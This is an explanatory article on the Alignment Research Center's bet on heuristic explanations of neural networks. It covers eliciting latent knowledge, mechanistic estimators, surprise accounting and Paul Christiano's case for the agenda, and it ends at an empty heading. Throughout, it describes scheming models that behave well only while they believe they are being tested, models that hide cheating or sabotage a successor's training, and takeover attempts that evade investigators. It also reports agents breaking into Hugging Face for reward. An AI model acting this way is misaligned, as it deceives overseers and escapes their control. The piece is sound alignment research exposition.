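# The Alignment Research Center's bet on heuristic explanations of neural networks

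## The Alignment Research Center and the problem it works on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that is trying to build a mathematical method for explaining what neural networks do. ARC says on its home page that its mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. In practice, that means training them to be helpful and honest, and not to manipulate or deceive their users.

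A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights with an automatic procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts them repeatedly until the network scores well on a large set of examples. Nobody can explain in much detail why the finished network behaves as it does. ARC's researchers want to do so with heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is a formal description of why a computation behaves as it does, and it supports a numerical estimate of behaviour nobody has yet observed. It is not a proof, and a human need not be able to read it.

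*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says this has given ARC a reputation for being unusually abstract. It compares ARC's work with mechanistic interpretability, a larger and more hands-on field whose researchers take trained networks apart to learn what each part does.

### People and history

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he had led alignment research at OpenAI for the previous four years. He had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and which led to ChatGPT.

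ARC used to house a second team, ARC Evals, which tested what AI companies' models could do. According to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, METR originated as this team, and Christiano no longer has any role there. It became a separate organisation under Beth Barnes and later took the name METR. ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and takes its name from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

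From 2024 to 2026 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Jacob Hilton became ARC's executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme (*Jacob Hilton*). In the summer of 2026 Christiano returned as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano (2026) announced the change in *Returning to ARC* and said he would focus mainly on ARC's research agenda for the next six months. He still advises the government agency, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

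The Alignment Research Center's team page lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Winer, whose background is in statistical physics, wrote the most recent public overview of the agenda, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He says he speaks for himself and not for the whole organisation.

### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

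Training needs a loss function, a formula that turns a model's behaviour on an example into a penalty. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends only on what the model did on the examples developers gave it.

Suppose training could produce either of two models. The honest model always answers truthfully. The pretender has a different aim, which it thinks it can pursue only if it is deployed, so it answers truthfully as long as it believes it is in training. Both models give the same answers on every training example and incur the same loss, so training does not favour the honest one. Further tests only show developers how the model behaves in more cases, so they help only if the pretender mistakes a test for deployment and behaves differently.

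In deceptive alignment, or scheming, a model behaves well in training because this serves other aims that it will pursue later. Christiano also worries about a simpler failure, in which the model has no long-range plans and aims only for a high score. If developers penalise the cheating they notice, such a model might stop cheating or learn to cheat where they will not notice, since either would avoid the penalty. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made concealed cheating look more likely. A schemer could be even harder to spot. He writes that current systems can already recognise an evaluation, so a model whose aim was wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and further training might make it more capable without correcting its aims. He considers this quite possible, without claiming that it will happen, and says developers have crude tools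 for preventing it.

ARC proposes penalising a model for how it computes as well as for what it visibly does. In reply to a reader of his post, Christiano explains that a loss based on behaviour cannot depend on what the model would do in situations that training leaves out, so anyone relying on it is betting on how the model will generalise. He says that a loss based on a mechanistic estimate might take that unseen behaviour into account. Such an estimate is deduced from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen.

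### The diamond in the vault

ARC described an early version of the problem in its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. A planning algorithm searches for a sequence after which the predicted footage looks good to the owner.

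Many such sequences keep the diamond safe, but there may also be one that ends with a thief holding the diamond and a screen in front of the lens showing a picture of it. The owner sees the same footage either way. To predict the footage correctly in the case of the theft, the model probably has to represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculations, and in that limited sense it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center roughly describes the aim as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model has it.

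A model could be trained to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people are sure of the answer, but it could pass this training in two different ways. It might put its own picture of the vault into words, or it might work out what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. These methods agree whenever the person is right, but give different answers when someone has fooled the cameras. The trainers can't supply correct labels for those cases because the footage has fooled them too. ELK is therefore similar in structure to deceptive alignment, although here the model need not have any hostile aim. In its announcement of ELK, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

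ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. In an early round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them, but nobody solved the problem. Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) explains that by 2024 ARC had dropped most of the approaches in the original report. Heuristic explanations had become its main approach.

The link between the two is still incomplete. It would be useful to define "the diamond is in the vault" as whatever hidden fact causes the regular patterns in the footage, and a good explanation of the predicting model might identify that cause. Christiano says his thoughts about why this should work are "far from a complete story". For now, ARC concentrates on quantities that already have precise definitions.

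### Worst-case guarantees, and how ARC looks for them

ARC's researchers do not rule out that ordinary training produces honest models, but they want a method that would work even if it does not. By a worst-case guarantee, they mean assurance that a method works however the model turned out. If a method is safe only when the model generalises in a friendly way, developers need to know that it did. They cannot learn this from good behaviour in training, because the pretender behaves well there too. Christiano says he cares most that ARC's methods would probably still work if competitive training reliably produced models that game it. He thinks other approaches rely on hoping that some adjustable detail of training will steer the model away from this without much loss of performance.

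Christiano and colleagues describe their working method as an adversarial game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who tries to construct a case in which the strategy fails. The builder then repairs the proposal or starts again. The breaker does not have to show that the bad case is likely. The Alignment Research Center says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if there is "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

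A suggestion from Curiel, a reader of the ELK report, shows how a round might go. Curiel proposed, as a basic builder move, putting a small chip in the diamond that constantly sends a cryptographically signed and timestamped signal, and requiring the AI to keep the signal going. That would make a picture in front of the lens useless. A breaker could answer that the signal proves only that the chip is running, and that a capable enough system might keep it running with the diamond elsewhere. Better sensors make tampering harder and may be well worth adding in practice, but they don't give the owner a way to get at the information inside the model.

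This method lets researchers discard most ideas on paper, without building anything, so they can consider a great many. ARC acknowledges that it may also lead them to discard ideas that would have worked well on real networks, which have helpful structure that the breaker's invented cases lack. The standard also applies to ARC's own approach. Hilton notes in his overview that for explanations to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must have one, and a single counterexample could be an obstacle.

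### The plan in five steps

Winer's overview describes how ARC hopes to get from explanations to a safe model. In plain terms the pipeline runs as follows.

1. Watch training. Monitoring software follows the network while it learns and detects new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Record the structure. The software converts what it finds into "advice", a description that a later algorithm can use.
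3. Estimate. An estimator, which is an algorithm that takes a computation and an explanation of it and returns a best guess of some quantity, uses the weights and the advice to predict how the model behaves, without relying on samples of its outputs.
4. Apply this to real inputs. Researchers give the estimator a description of the requests the model will actually meet, and it returns a safety-relevant figure such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
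5. Train against the estimate. Gradient descent adjusts the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low.

The first step is there because of a breaker's argument. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that, as Winer describes it, nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the finished code than from running it. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the structure form would not face the same obstacle.

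Winer uses "catastrophic failure" to mean both direct dangers, such as a coup, and indirect ones, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. The third and fourth steps are attractive because developers could in principle get a useful estimate for a failure they had never seen, even in testing.

The system would output a number, not a description of the model's motives, so the word "trying" would never appear. Christiano told a reader who had asked about chess programs that if a program sometimes chose not to play well, its estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, because a proper explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes trying lead to winning. Similarly, when a model begins a takeover attempt, he expects a jump in the estimated chance that an investigation would uncover something horribly wrong. He acknowledges that this does not cover a takeover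 so thorough that the investigators would find nothing.

Training against the estimate is also risky, because a model that games behavioural tests might learn to game the explanations instead. Another reader raised this concern, and Christiano answered that ARC would apply the same worst-case analysis to the finished algorithm, checking that it still gives good behaviour when the model is actively working to get a low loss. This is a reasonable standard, but setting it does not show that any method can meet it.

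This is a long-horizon bet because nearly all of the plan has to work before the main benefit arrives. An estimator that handles only artificial inputs cannot give the chance of catastrophe in real use, and one that a model can fool is dangerous to train against. The fifth step also requires a catastrophe detector, a program that judges, perhaps slowly, whether an output is catastrophic. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and that ARC will not be able to test techniques for this for years. He also reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that its researchers have spent very little time on real data. Christiano, who gives ARC roughly a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, says it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained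 networks to the standard it has set itself.

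## How a heuristic explanation predicts what a computation does

ARC's plan needs an algorithm that turns an explanation of a network into a number. The idea comes from how mathematicians make good guesses about things they cannot prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described this kind of guessing and asked whether precise rules could capture it.

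The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Among the whole numbers up to some large N, roughly one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, about one number in (ln N)² would start a twin pair, so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. That figure grows without limit as N grows, which is a good reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

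The calculation relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. If we know only the averages of A and B, written E[A] and E[B], we guess that E[AB] = E[A] × E[B]. We revise the guess if we find a relation. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections, including this one, together raise the estimate for twin primes by about 30 percent.

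A correction can completely overturn an estimate. The same method assigns probability 1 to the false conclusion that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The method's probabilities account for chance, but not for relations that nobody has noticed.

### The estimator

An estimator G would make such guesses automatically. In the notation G(X | π), X is an exact mathematical expression for some number, π is the explanation, and G returns a best guess of X given π. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which X is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120.

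With no explanation, G treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so it returns 20 × 4.5 = 90. If π is a short calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding a calculation showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. Once π contains all twenty calculations, G returns 78, the correct total. G does not search for these calculations itself, just as a proof checker does not search for proofs, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the quality of the explanations it receives.

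A small logical circuit shows how an explanation can point out a relation. Let x, y and w be fair random bits, each 1 half the time, and consider the output

(x AND y) OR (x AND w).

Each half is 1 with probability 1/4. If the halves are presumed independent, both are 0 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the estimate for the output is 7/16. But both halves use x, and an explanation that includes this fact lets the estimator treat the two values of x separately. When x is 0, the output is 0. When x is 1, the output is y OR w, which is 1 with probability 3/4. The average of the two cases is 3/8, the true value.

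Christiano and colleagues give a slightly bigger circuit with three inputs. Presuming independence at each gate in turn gives 30/64, but the true answer is 2/8. The error again comes from a shared input.

True information can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 should raise the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the real sum is −1, so the proof has moved the guess further from it. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with an ideal estimator, and add that someone who picks arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed.

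### Carrying statistics through a network

A neural network is also a circuit, but its wires carry ordinary numbers. Each unit in a layer adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a simple function to the total, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An estimator can predict the network's average output without running it on examples by summarising the values at one layer with a few statistics and using them to work out the same statistics for the next.

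The crudest version, mean propagation, tracks only averages. Suppose the input to a ReLU follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance measures spread). Mean propagation applies the ReLU to the average input, 0, and predicts an average output of 0. This is too low, because the output is never negative and is positive half the time. The output's true mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341.

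Covariance propagation gets both numbers right because it tracks variances as well as means. It also tracks covariances, which measure how much two quantities rise and fall together. At each layer, it treats the incoming totals as Gaussian, with the means, variances and covariances it has calculated so far.

Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the output of one such ReLU from the output of another, and the two have unrelated inputs. The difference has mean 0.399 − 0.399 = 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Treating the difference as a Gaussian gives an estimated average of about 0.329 after the second layer's ReLU.

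If both of the first units read the same input, their outputs are always equal and the difference is always zero. Covariance propagation correctly estimates 0 for the second layer, because the covariance of the two outputs is 0.341 and the variance of their difference is therefore 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.341 = 0. An estimator that ignored the covariance would still return 0.329, the same mistake as ignoring the shared x in the logical circuit.

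Even with unrelated inputs, 0.329 is not quite right. The exact answer is 1/(2√π), about 0.282. In a quarter of cases both of the first units output zero, so the difference is exactly zero much more often than a bell curve allows. Cumulants can describe departures of this kind. They are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance or covariance, and for a Gaussian all the later ones are zero. For three quantities, the cumulant is what remains of the average product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

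κ(A, B, C) = E[ABC] − E[A]E[B]E[C] − Cov(A, B)E[C] − Cov(A, C)E[B] − Cov(B, C)E[A].

Cumulant propagation also tracks some of these higher statistics and presumes that the rest are zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. In the example, the fourth cumulant of the difference is about 0.56. A standard first-order correction for it lowers the estimate from 0.329 to about 0.313, closing roughly a third of the gap.

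A large network has far too many cumulants to track them all. For circuits of additions and multiplications, Christiano and colleagues define a version in which the explanation π is a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and the estimator sets all the others to zero. This is about the most concrete example there is of what a heuristic explanation might look like. The estimator can use the list even though a person might not learn much from reading it.

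This estimator can return impossible answers. Let A, B and C each have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the list includes the covariance of A with B and of B with C, both 0.9, but leaves out the covariance of A with C. The estimator sets the missing covariance to zero and calculates that the average of (A − 2B + C)² is −1.2, although a square is never negative. In this case, a sensible repair is to assume that A and C are related only through B, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and changes the answer to 0.42. Similar failures occur with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for those that avoided an exponential increase in running time.

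### What "mechanistic" means

These estimates are mechanistic in ARC's sense because they come from a computation's structure, not from extrapolating its observed behaviour. In his overview for ARC, Winer illustrates the idea by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (a little over a billion) have an even number of prime factors.

Suppose someone checks 100 of them at random and finds that 60 have an even number. Sampling gives an estimate of 60 percent, assuming the other numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimator might instead start by presuming that even and odd are equally common, and that the answer for one number gives no information about the answer for another. It then counts 60 for the numbers it has checked and half of the rest. The total is 2^29 + 10, so the estimated share exceeds one half by about one part in a hundred million.

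Both presumptions could have been badly wrong. Mathematicians can prove that even and odd are about equally common, but Winer says the independence of different numbers remains unproven. It would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about primes. If independence failed, ARC would expect there to be an argument that explained why and that the estimator could use.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has a more extreme example. A function takes n bits, so it has 2^n possible inputs. The only explanation available suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because no structure found in the function connects the hundred inputs to the others. With n = 100, this is less than one in 10^28.

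If the function does always return 1, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimator is about as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a function would have a short explanation, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving it. This rule makes more sense when the function is a model that might be pretending, though it looks perverse as a way of estimating an average. Good answers cannot mislead an estimator that does not extrapolate from them.

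Winer also applies the rule to the parts of a network. A mechanistic estimator may not assume that two neurons are generally active together just because they were on 100 samples. Analysing each neuron separately is not enough, since deception would lie in how the parts interact. He wants to break the model into pieces that are individually simple and "can't conspire against you". He suggests that the terms in a good estimate should have no known correlation with each other.

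A mechanistic estimator can use randomness. The estimator in the prime-factor example could roll dice to choose which numbers to check, as long as it drew no conclusions about the others. Conversely, Christiano and colleagues point out that using a fixed formula to generate random-looking inputs would make sampling deterministic but not mechanistic. Sampling would work equally well on a circuit scrambled beyond recognition, so a sampling estimate can't depend on understanding the circuit.

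A structural argument can also be much faster than sampling. Distinguishing a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2^−256 from one that does so with probability 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples. For many circuits, a structural argument can distinguish them in a tiny fraction of that time. ARC conjectures more generally that, with a short explanation, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling in the same running time, but this conjecture is not part of the definition.

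### Why not use proofs, or explanations people can read?

A proof is also deduced from structure, and it provides certainty, but ARC thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) on a simple algorithmic task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but required a very long proof. A lower bound of 0 percent required no work to prove. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length.

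But the bounds became much looser as the proofs became shorter. A proof has to assume the worst case for every way the parts of the network might interfere with one another, even when the interference makes no difference in practice. Proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although a tenth is the obvious guess for digits with no known pattern. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same small transformer that estimated the interference instead of bounding it. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but they came without any guarantee, and the model was tiny.

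Interpretability researchers already presume independence informally. If they find that one neuron detects curves and that strong weights connect it to a later curve detector, they usually say that the first helps to drive the second. To prove this, they would have to rule out another neuron that cancels the effect, but they assume there is none unless somebody finds one.

Unlike most of that field, ARC does not aim for explanations that people can understand. It expects the structure inside a network to be too complicated for a person to understand in full, so it wants explanations in a formal language that only the estimator has to process. An explanation might be as large as the network and as hard to understand. ARC therefore needs a way to measure an explanation's quality that does not depend on whether people find it convincing.

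### Surprise accounting

ARC's proposed measure is surprise accounting. It counts how much of a phenomenon remains a coincidence after the explanation, and adds the coincidences in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. A lower total means a better explanation.

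The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit's top and bottom halves use the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE. There are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output seems equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, which makes it one bit of surprise, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

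An observer might then notice that the final gate is an OR. This adds one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the 256 TRUE outputs now contribute 256 × log₂(4/3) bits, or about 106.25. The total drops to 107.25 bits.

Next, the observer notices a pattern in the NOT gates that makes corresponding points in the two halves tend to have opposite values. The tendency weakens at each layer, leaving a correlation of only −0.125 at the final gate. Describing the pattern takes another 15 bits, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The total is 107.17 bits, hardly an improvement. The observer then notices that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation, because it means the bottom half always computes the opposite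 of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always is. The total is now 23 bits, all of them in the explanation.

| What the observer has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

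The method also deals with explanations that are correct but unhelpful. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 bits, so it is no better than having no explanation. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation shorter than a list, and then a list is good enough.

In this example the best explanation happens to be a proof. The circuit's designer could confirm that there was nothing more to find, because he had built the bottom half by copying and negating the top. For a trained network, somebody has to decide how many bits of surprise to count for each part of an explanation, which depends on what else the network might have looked like. One bit is a natural choice for noticing an OR that could have been an AND, but it is much less clear how many bits to count for a statement about millions of weights. ARC hopes eventually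 to find explanations automatically by adjusting them to reduce the total surprise, so these choices would matter a great deal.

### The search for a formal standard

Surprise accounting compares explanations, but it assumes an estimator that responds to them sensibly. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, so if it has a proof that a quantity is not negative, it should never return a negative estimate. Its estimate should not change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. It should presume that quantities are independent unless an argument suggests a relation. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs, since it can return a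 negative estimate for a square.

The paper from 2024 tried to add a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations says that your best guess of what you will believe after learning more is what you believe now. If you expected to revise your guess upwards, you should have done so already. Christiano and colleagues carried this over to estimators as a property they call iterated estimation:

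G(G(X | Π) | Π′) = G(X | Π′).

Here Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a subset of it. In the digit example, an estimator given only the calculation for √101 estimates 90.5. If it must also estimate what its answer will be once it is given the calculation for √102, it should again return 90.5. A stronger version, error orthogonality, also requires that the estimator's estimates of other quantities not help it predict its error on X.

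These requirements are appealing but don't narrow the search much. An estimator could cheat to satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and returning its present estimate. The equations also apply G to expressions that contain G, so they barely constrain how G handles an ordinary sum or circuit.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an outside standard, which they call accuracy. Instead of asking whether errors look unpredictable to the estimator, it asks whether they average out over a known collection of problems. Let P be some quantity that is easy to calculate for each problem. An estimator f is accurate with respect to P if

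E[(X − f(X)) × P] = 0,

where the average runs over the collection. This means that adding a multiple of P to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. For example, let X be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the estimator return 3b. Its errors average zero, but each error is exactly 2a, so anyone who knew a could predict it. The estimator isn't accurate with respect to a.

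They tested this standard on two problems, and it did badly on both. One was to estimate the average product of several related Gaussian quantities. Calculating an accurate estimate as a weighted sum of even a few simple predictors is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They conjecture that allowing other kinds of estimates would not help.

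The other problem concerned the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Calculating it quickly becomes impractical as the grid grows, but ordinary linear regression can combine three simple, rough estimates into an accurate one. The result is sometimes negative even when every number in the grid is positive, which is impossible for a permanent. A more natural way to combine the three estimates avoids this, but it fails the test of accuracy. The more sensible estimator was therefore ruled out by this standard, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

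The terms "heuristic explanation", "reasonable estimator" and "mechanistic" have no full formal definitions. ARC acknowledges this about "mechanistic", and says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts to guide their work. This informal understanding is probably enough for studying particular methods, since anyone can run cumulant propagation on a small network and compare its estimate with the true average. It is less satisfactory for ARC's general conjectures, because if somebody found a behaviour that no known kind of explanation could account for, there would be no agreed way to tell whether the conjecture had failed or the right kind of explanation was still missing.

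## Why ARC's researchers make the bet now

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which leaves little time for research as far from finished as ARC's. He also says there is plenty of other urgent work in alignment. But leading ARC was still his main job in November 2026, when he and Wiblin published his lectures on takeover risk.

He gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He regards ARC's method as a backup plan in case the methods developers now rely on stop working. He gives numbers for several of his premises, so a reader who disagrees with one can work out how much the disagreement matters.

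### Existing methods could fail together

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI. He says a breakdown would mean that developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

Christiano says his estimate of the chance of a takeover is similar, partly by coincidence. The two probabilities are different because, if existing methods broke down, researchers might still find a new one, or countries and companies might agree not to build systems they couldn't control. In the other 70–80 percent of cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might apply them badly and lose control anyway. He counts this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's, since a technical person could instead help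 developers apply known methods well.

He sorts most alignment research by its goal. Some researchers adjust the details of training to make a model more likely to generalise well. Others build monitoring and controls so that a takeover attempt would fail, or change training so that it doesn't reward such attempts. A third group looks for signs of misalignment, for instance through evaluations.

If capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the process, then adjusting the details of training won't help. Monitoring works only while people can recognise a malicious action, at least after another AI system has pointed it out. Even optimists about monitoring typically expect people to lose this ability at some point, and people would then be unable to tell whether their AI assistants had found a real threat or raised a false alarm. Better detection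 would show developers that they had a problem, but they would have to respond with the same training adjustments and controls, or by slowing down.

Suppose three methods each have a 50 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. If the methods all depend on the same fact about how models generalise, all three fail together half the time. A fourth method that depends on that fact would add no protection, but a worst-case method like the one ARC wants would.

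Christiano names one other large body of work with an aim similar to ARC's. This is the more ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability, which looks for explanations strong enough to train against. He thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed. Some of the researchers pursuing that similar aim have since changed focus. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift makes ARC less likely to duplicate someone else's work, but it also shows that researchers with a comparable long-term goal found other problems more pressing.

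The 20–30 percent chance of breakdown is a guess, and one reader of Christiano's post thought it much too low. The reader argued that most of what developers call alignment consists of adding practice tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique now in use has a serious chance of working on much stronger systems. Christiano replied that he counts such tinkering as an existing method and has more hope for it. If the reader is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano thinks. Someone who put the chance of breakdown at 5 percent would value the backup about a fifth as much as he does.

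### Delay would not be enough

Christiano expects that if existing methods broke down, slowing AI development would give researchers months or years, rather than decades, to find something better. He thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, and probably wouldn't happen, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

He expects those months or years to be chaotic. Immediate threats would occupy much of the attention of the few people able to respond. AI systems would speed up some kinds of work more than others, and their strategic advice and conceptual research might remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. Running many copies of a capable system would help less with ideas that have to be developed in sequence. People would also need time to understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem before they could trust it.

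Christiano agrees that AI will help and that extra time could be very valuable, but he thinks earlier preparation still matters. When he pictures this period, he does not find himself thinking that "those future people will definitely figure it out". Preparation would help most with trust, because a team that already had a precise question and a test for a good answer could check what an AI proposed, instead of having to ask an untrusted system what the question should be.

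Recent progress has made this premise harder to defend for some of ARC's work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. Much of ARC's research is mathematics, and if AI systems will soon prove its theorems in days, proving them by hand now saves very little time. Choosing which theorems would make a model safe is probably harder to hand over to AI, because no automatic check can show whether the choice was right. The argument for preparation is therefore stronger for ARC's work on stating the problem than for its proofs.

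### Why researchers can start before the systems exist

Preparation is useful only if researchers know roughly what they are preparing for. Christiano cites his own 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment. By "prosaic" AI he meant AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Before transformers existed, he thought it plausible that a large neural network, coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, could reach human level, and that a form of reinforcement learning could train it. He thinks the essay describes 2026 well, and suspects that AI will change no more on the way to broadly superhuman systems than it has in the last ten years.

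The essay also gave a limit on how much researchers can gain by waiting. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends completely on some unknown feature of future systems, and the most likely version of that feature has probability p. Someone who prepares for that version now has a chance p of being right, so waiting to find out can make each hour of work at most 1/p times as useful. If p is one quarter, the gain is at most a factor of four. This is a real advantage, but researchers who wait may have little time left to work.

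Another reason to wait would be that the failures themselves might suggest a solution, but Christiano wouldn't bet on it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says nothing conceptually surprising needs to change between a model that does this for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. However, the summary of his lectures lists two things the attack lacked: seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely. Those sound like changes in a system's aims as well as its ability, and researchers might learn something by watching them appear.

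The 2016 essay is good evidence that someone could foresee the kind of system developers would build, but weaker evidence that anyone can work out the solution in advance. ARC dropped most of its 2021 approaches within about three years. Christiano also thinks the essay put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He now believes the large majority of alignment work should aim at understanding, and is asking the field to put a small share of its effort into the most promising new methods.

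### The two bets

ARC's plan rests mainly on two beliefs about explanations. The first, which Christiano thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives the examples of simulated billiard balls that unexpectedly gather on one side of the table and a search algorithm that succeeds 99 percent of the time when a programmer expected 1 percent. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment.

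Neural networks are not like this yet. Someone can test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a large set of randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works. Christiano believes such a model is much more complex than the billiard balls but not fundamentally different.

Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation is not too much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and have reliably been able to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so he hopes that, with the right setup, it could also find the explanations. He calls this bet much riskier and puts its chance of being right below 50 percent.

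ARC has known about this weak point for some time. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided an earlier version of the plan into three challenges: defining explanations formally, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour happens for the reason given in the explanation. The author had some intuition about why defining and checking explanations should be possible, but no simple story about why finding them should be.

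ARC's target has become clearer since then. In *Competing with sampling*, an ARC researcher says that aiming to outperform random sampling has led to the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022. Christiano thinks the bet is now specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A clearer target makes it easier to abandon the attempt early, but it does not show that gradient descent can find the explanations.

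### What the numbers add up to

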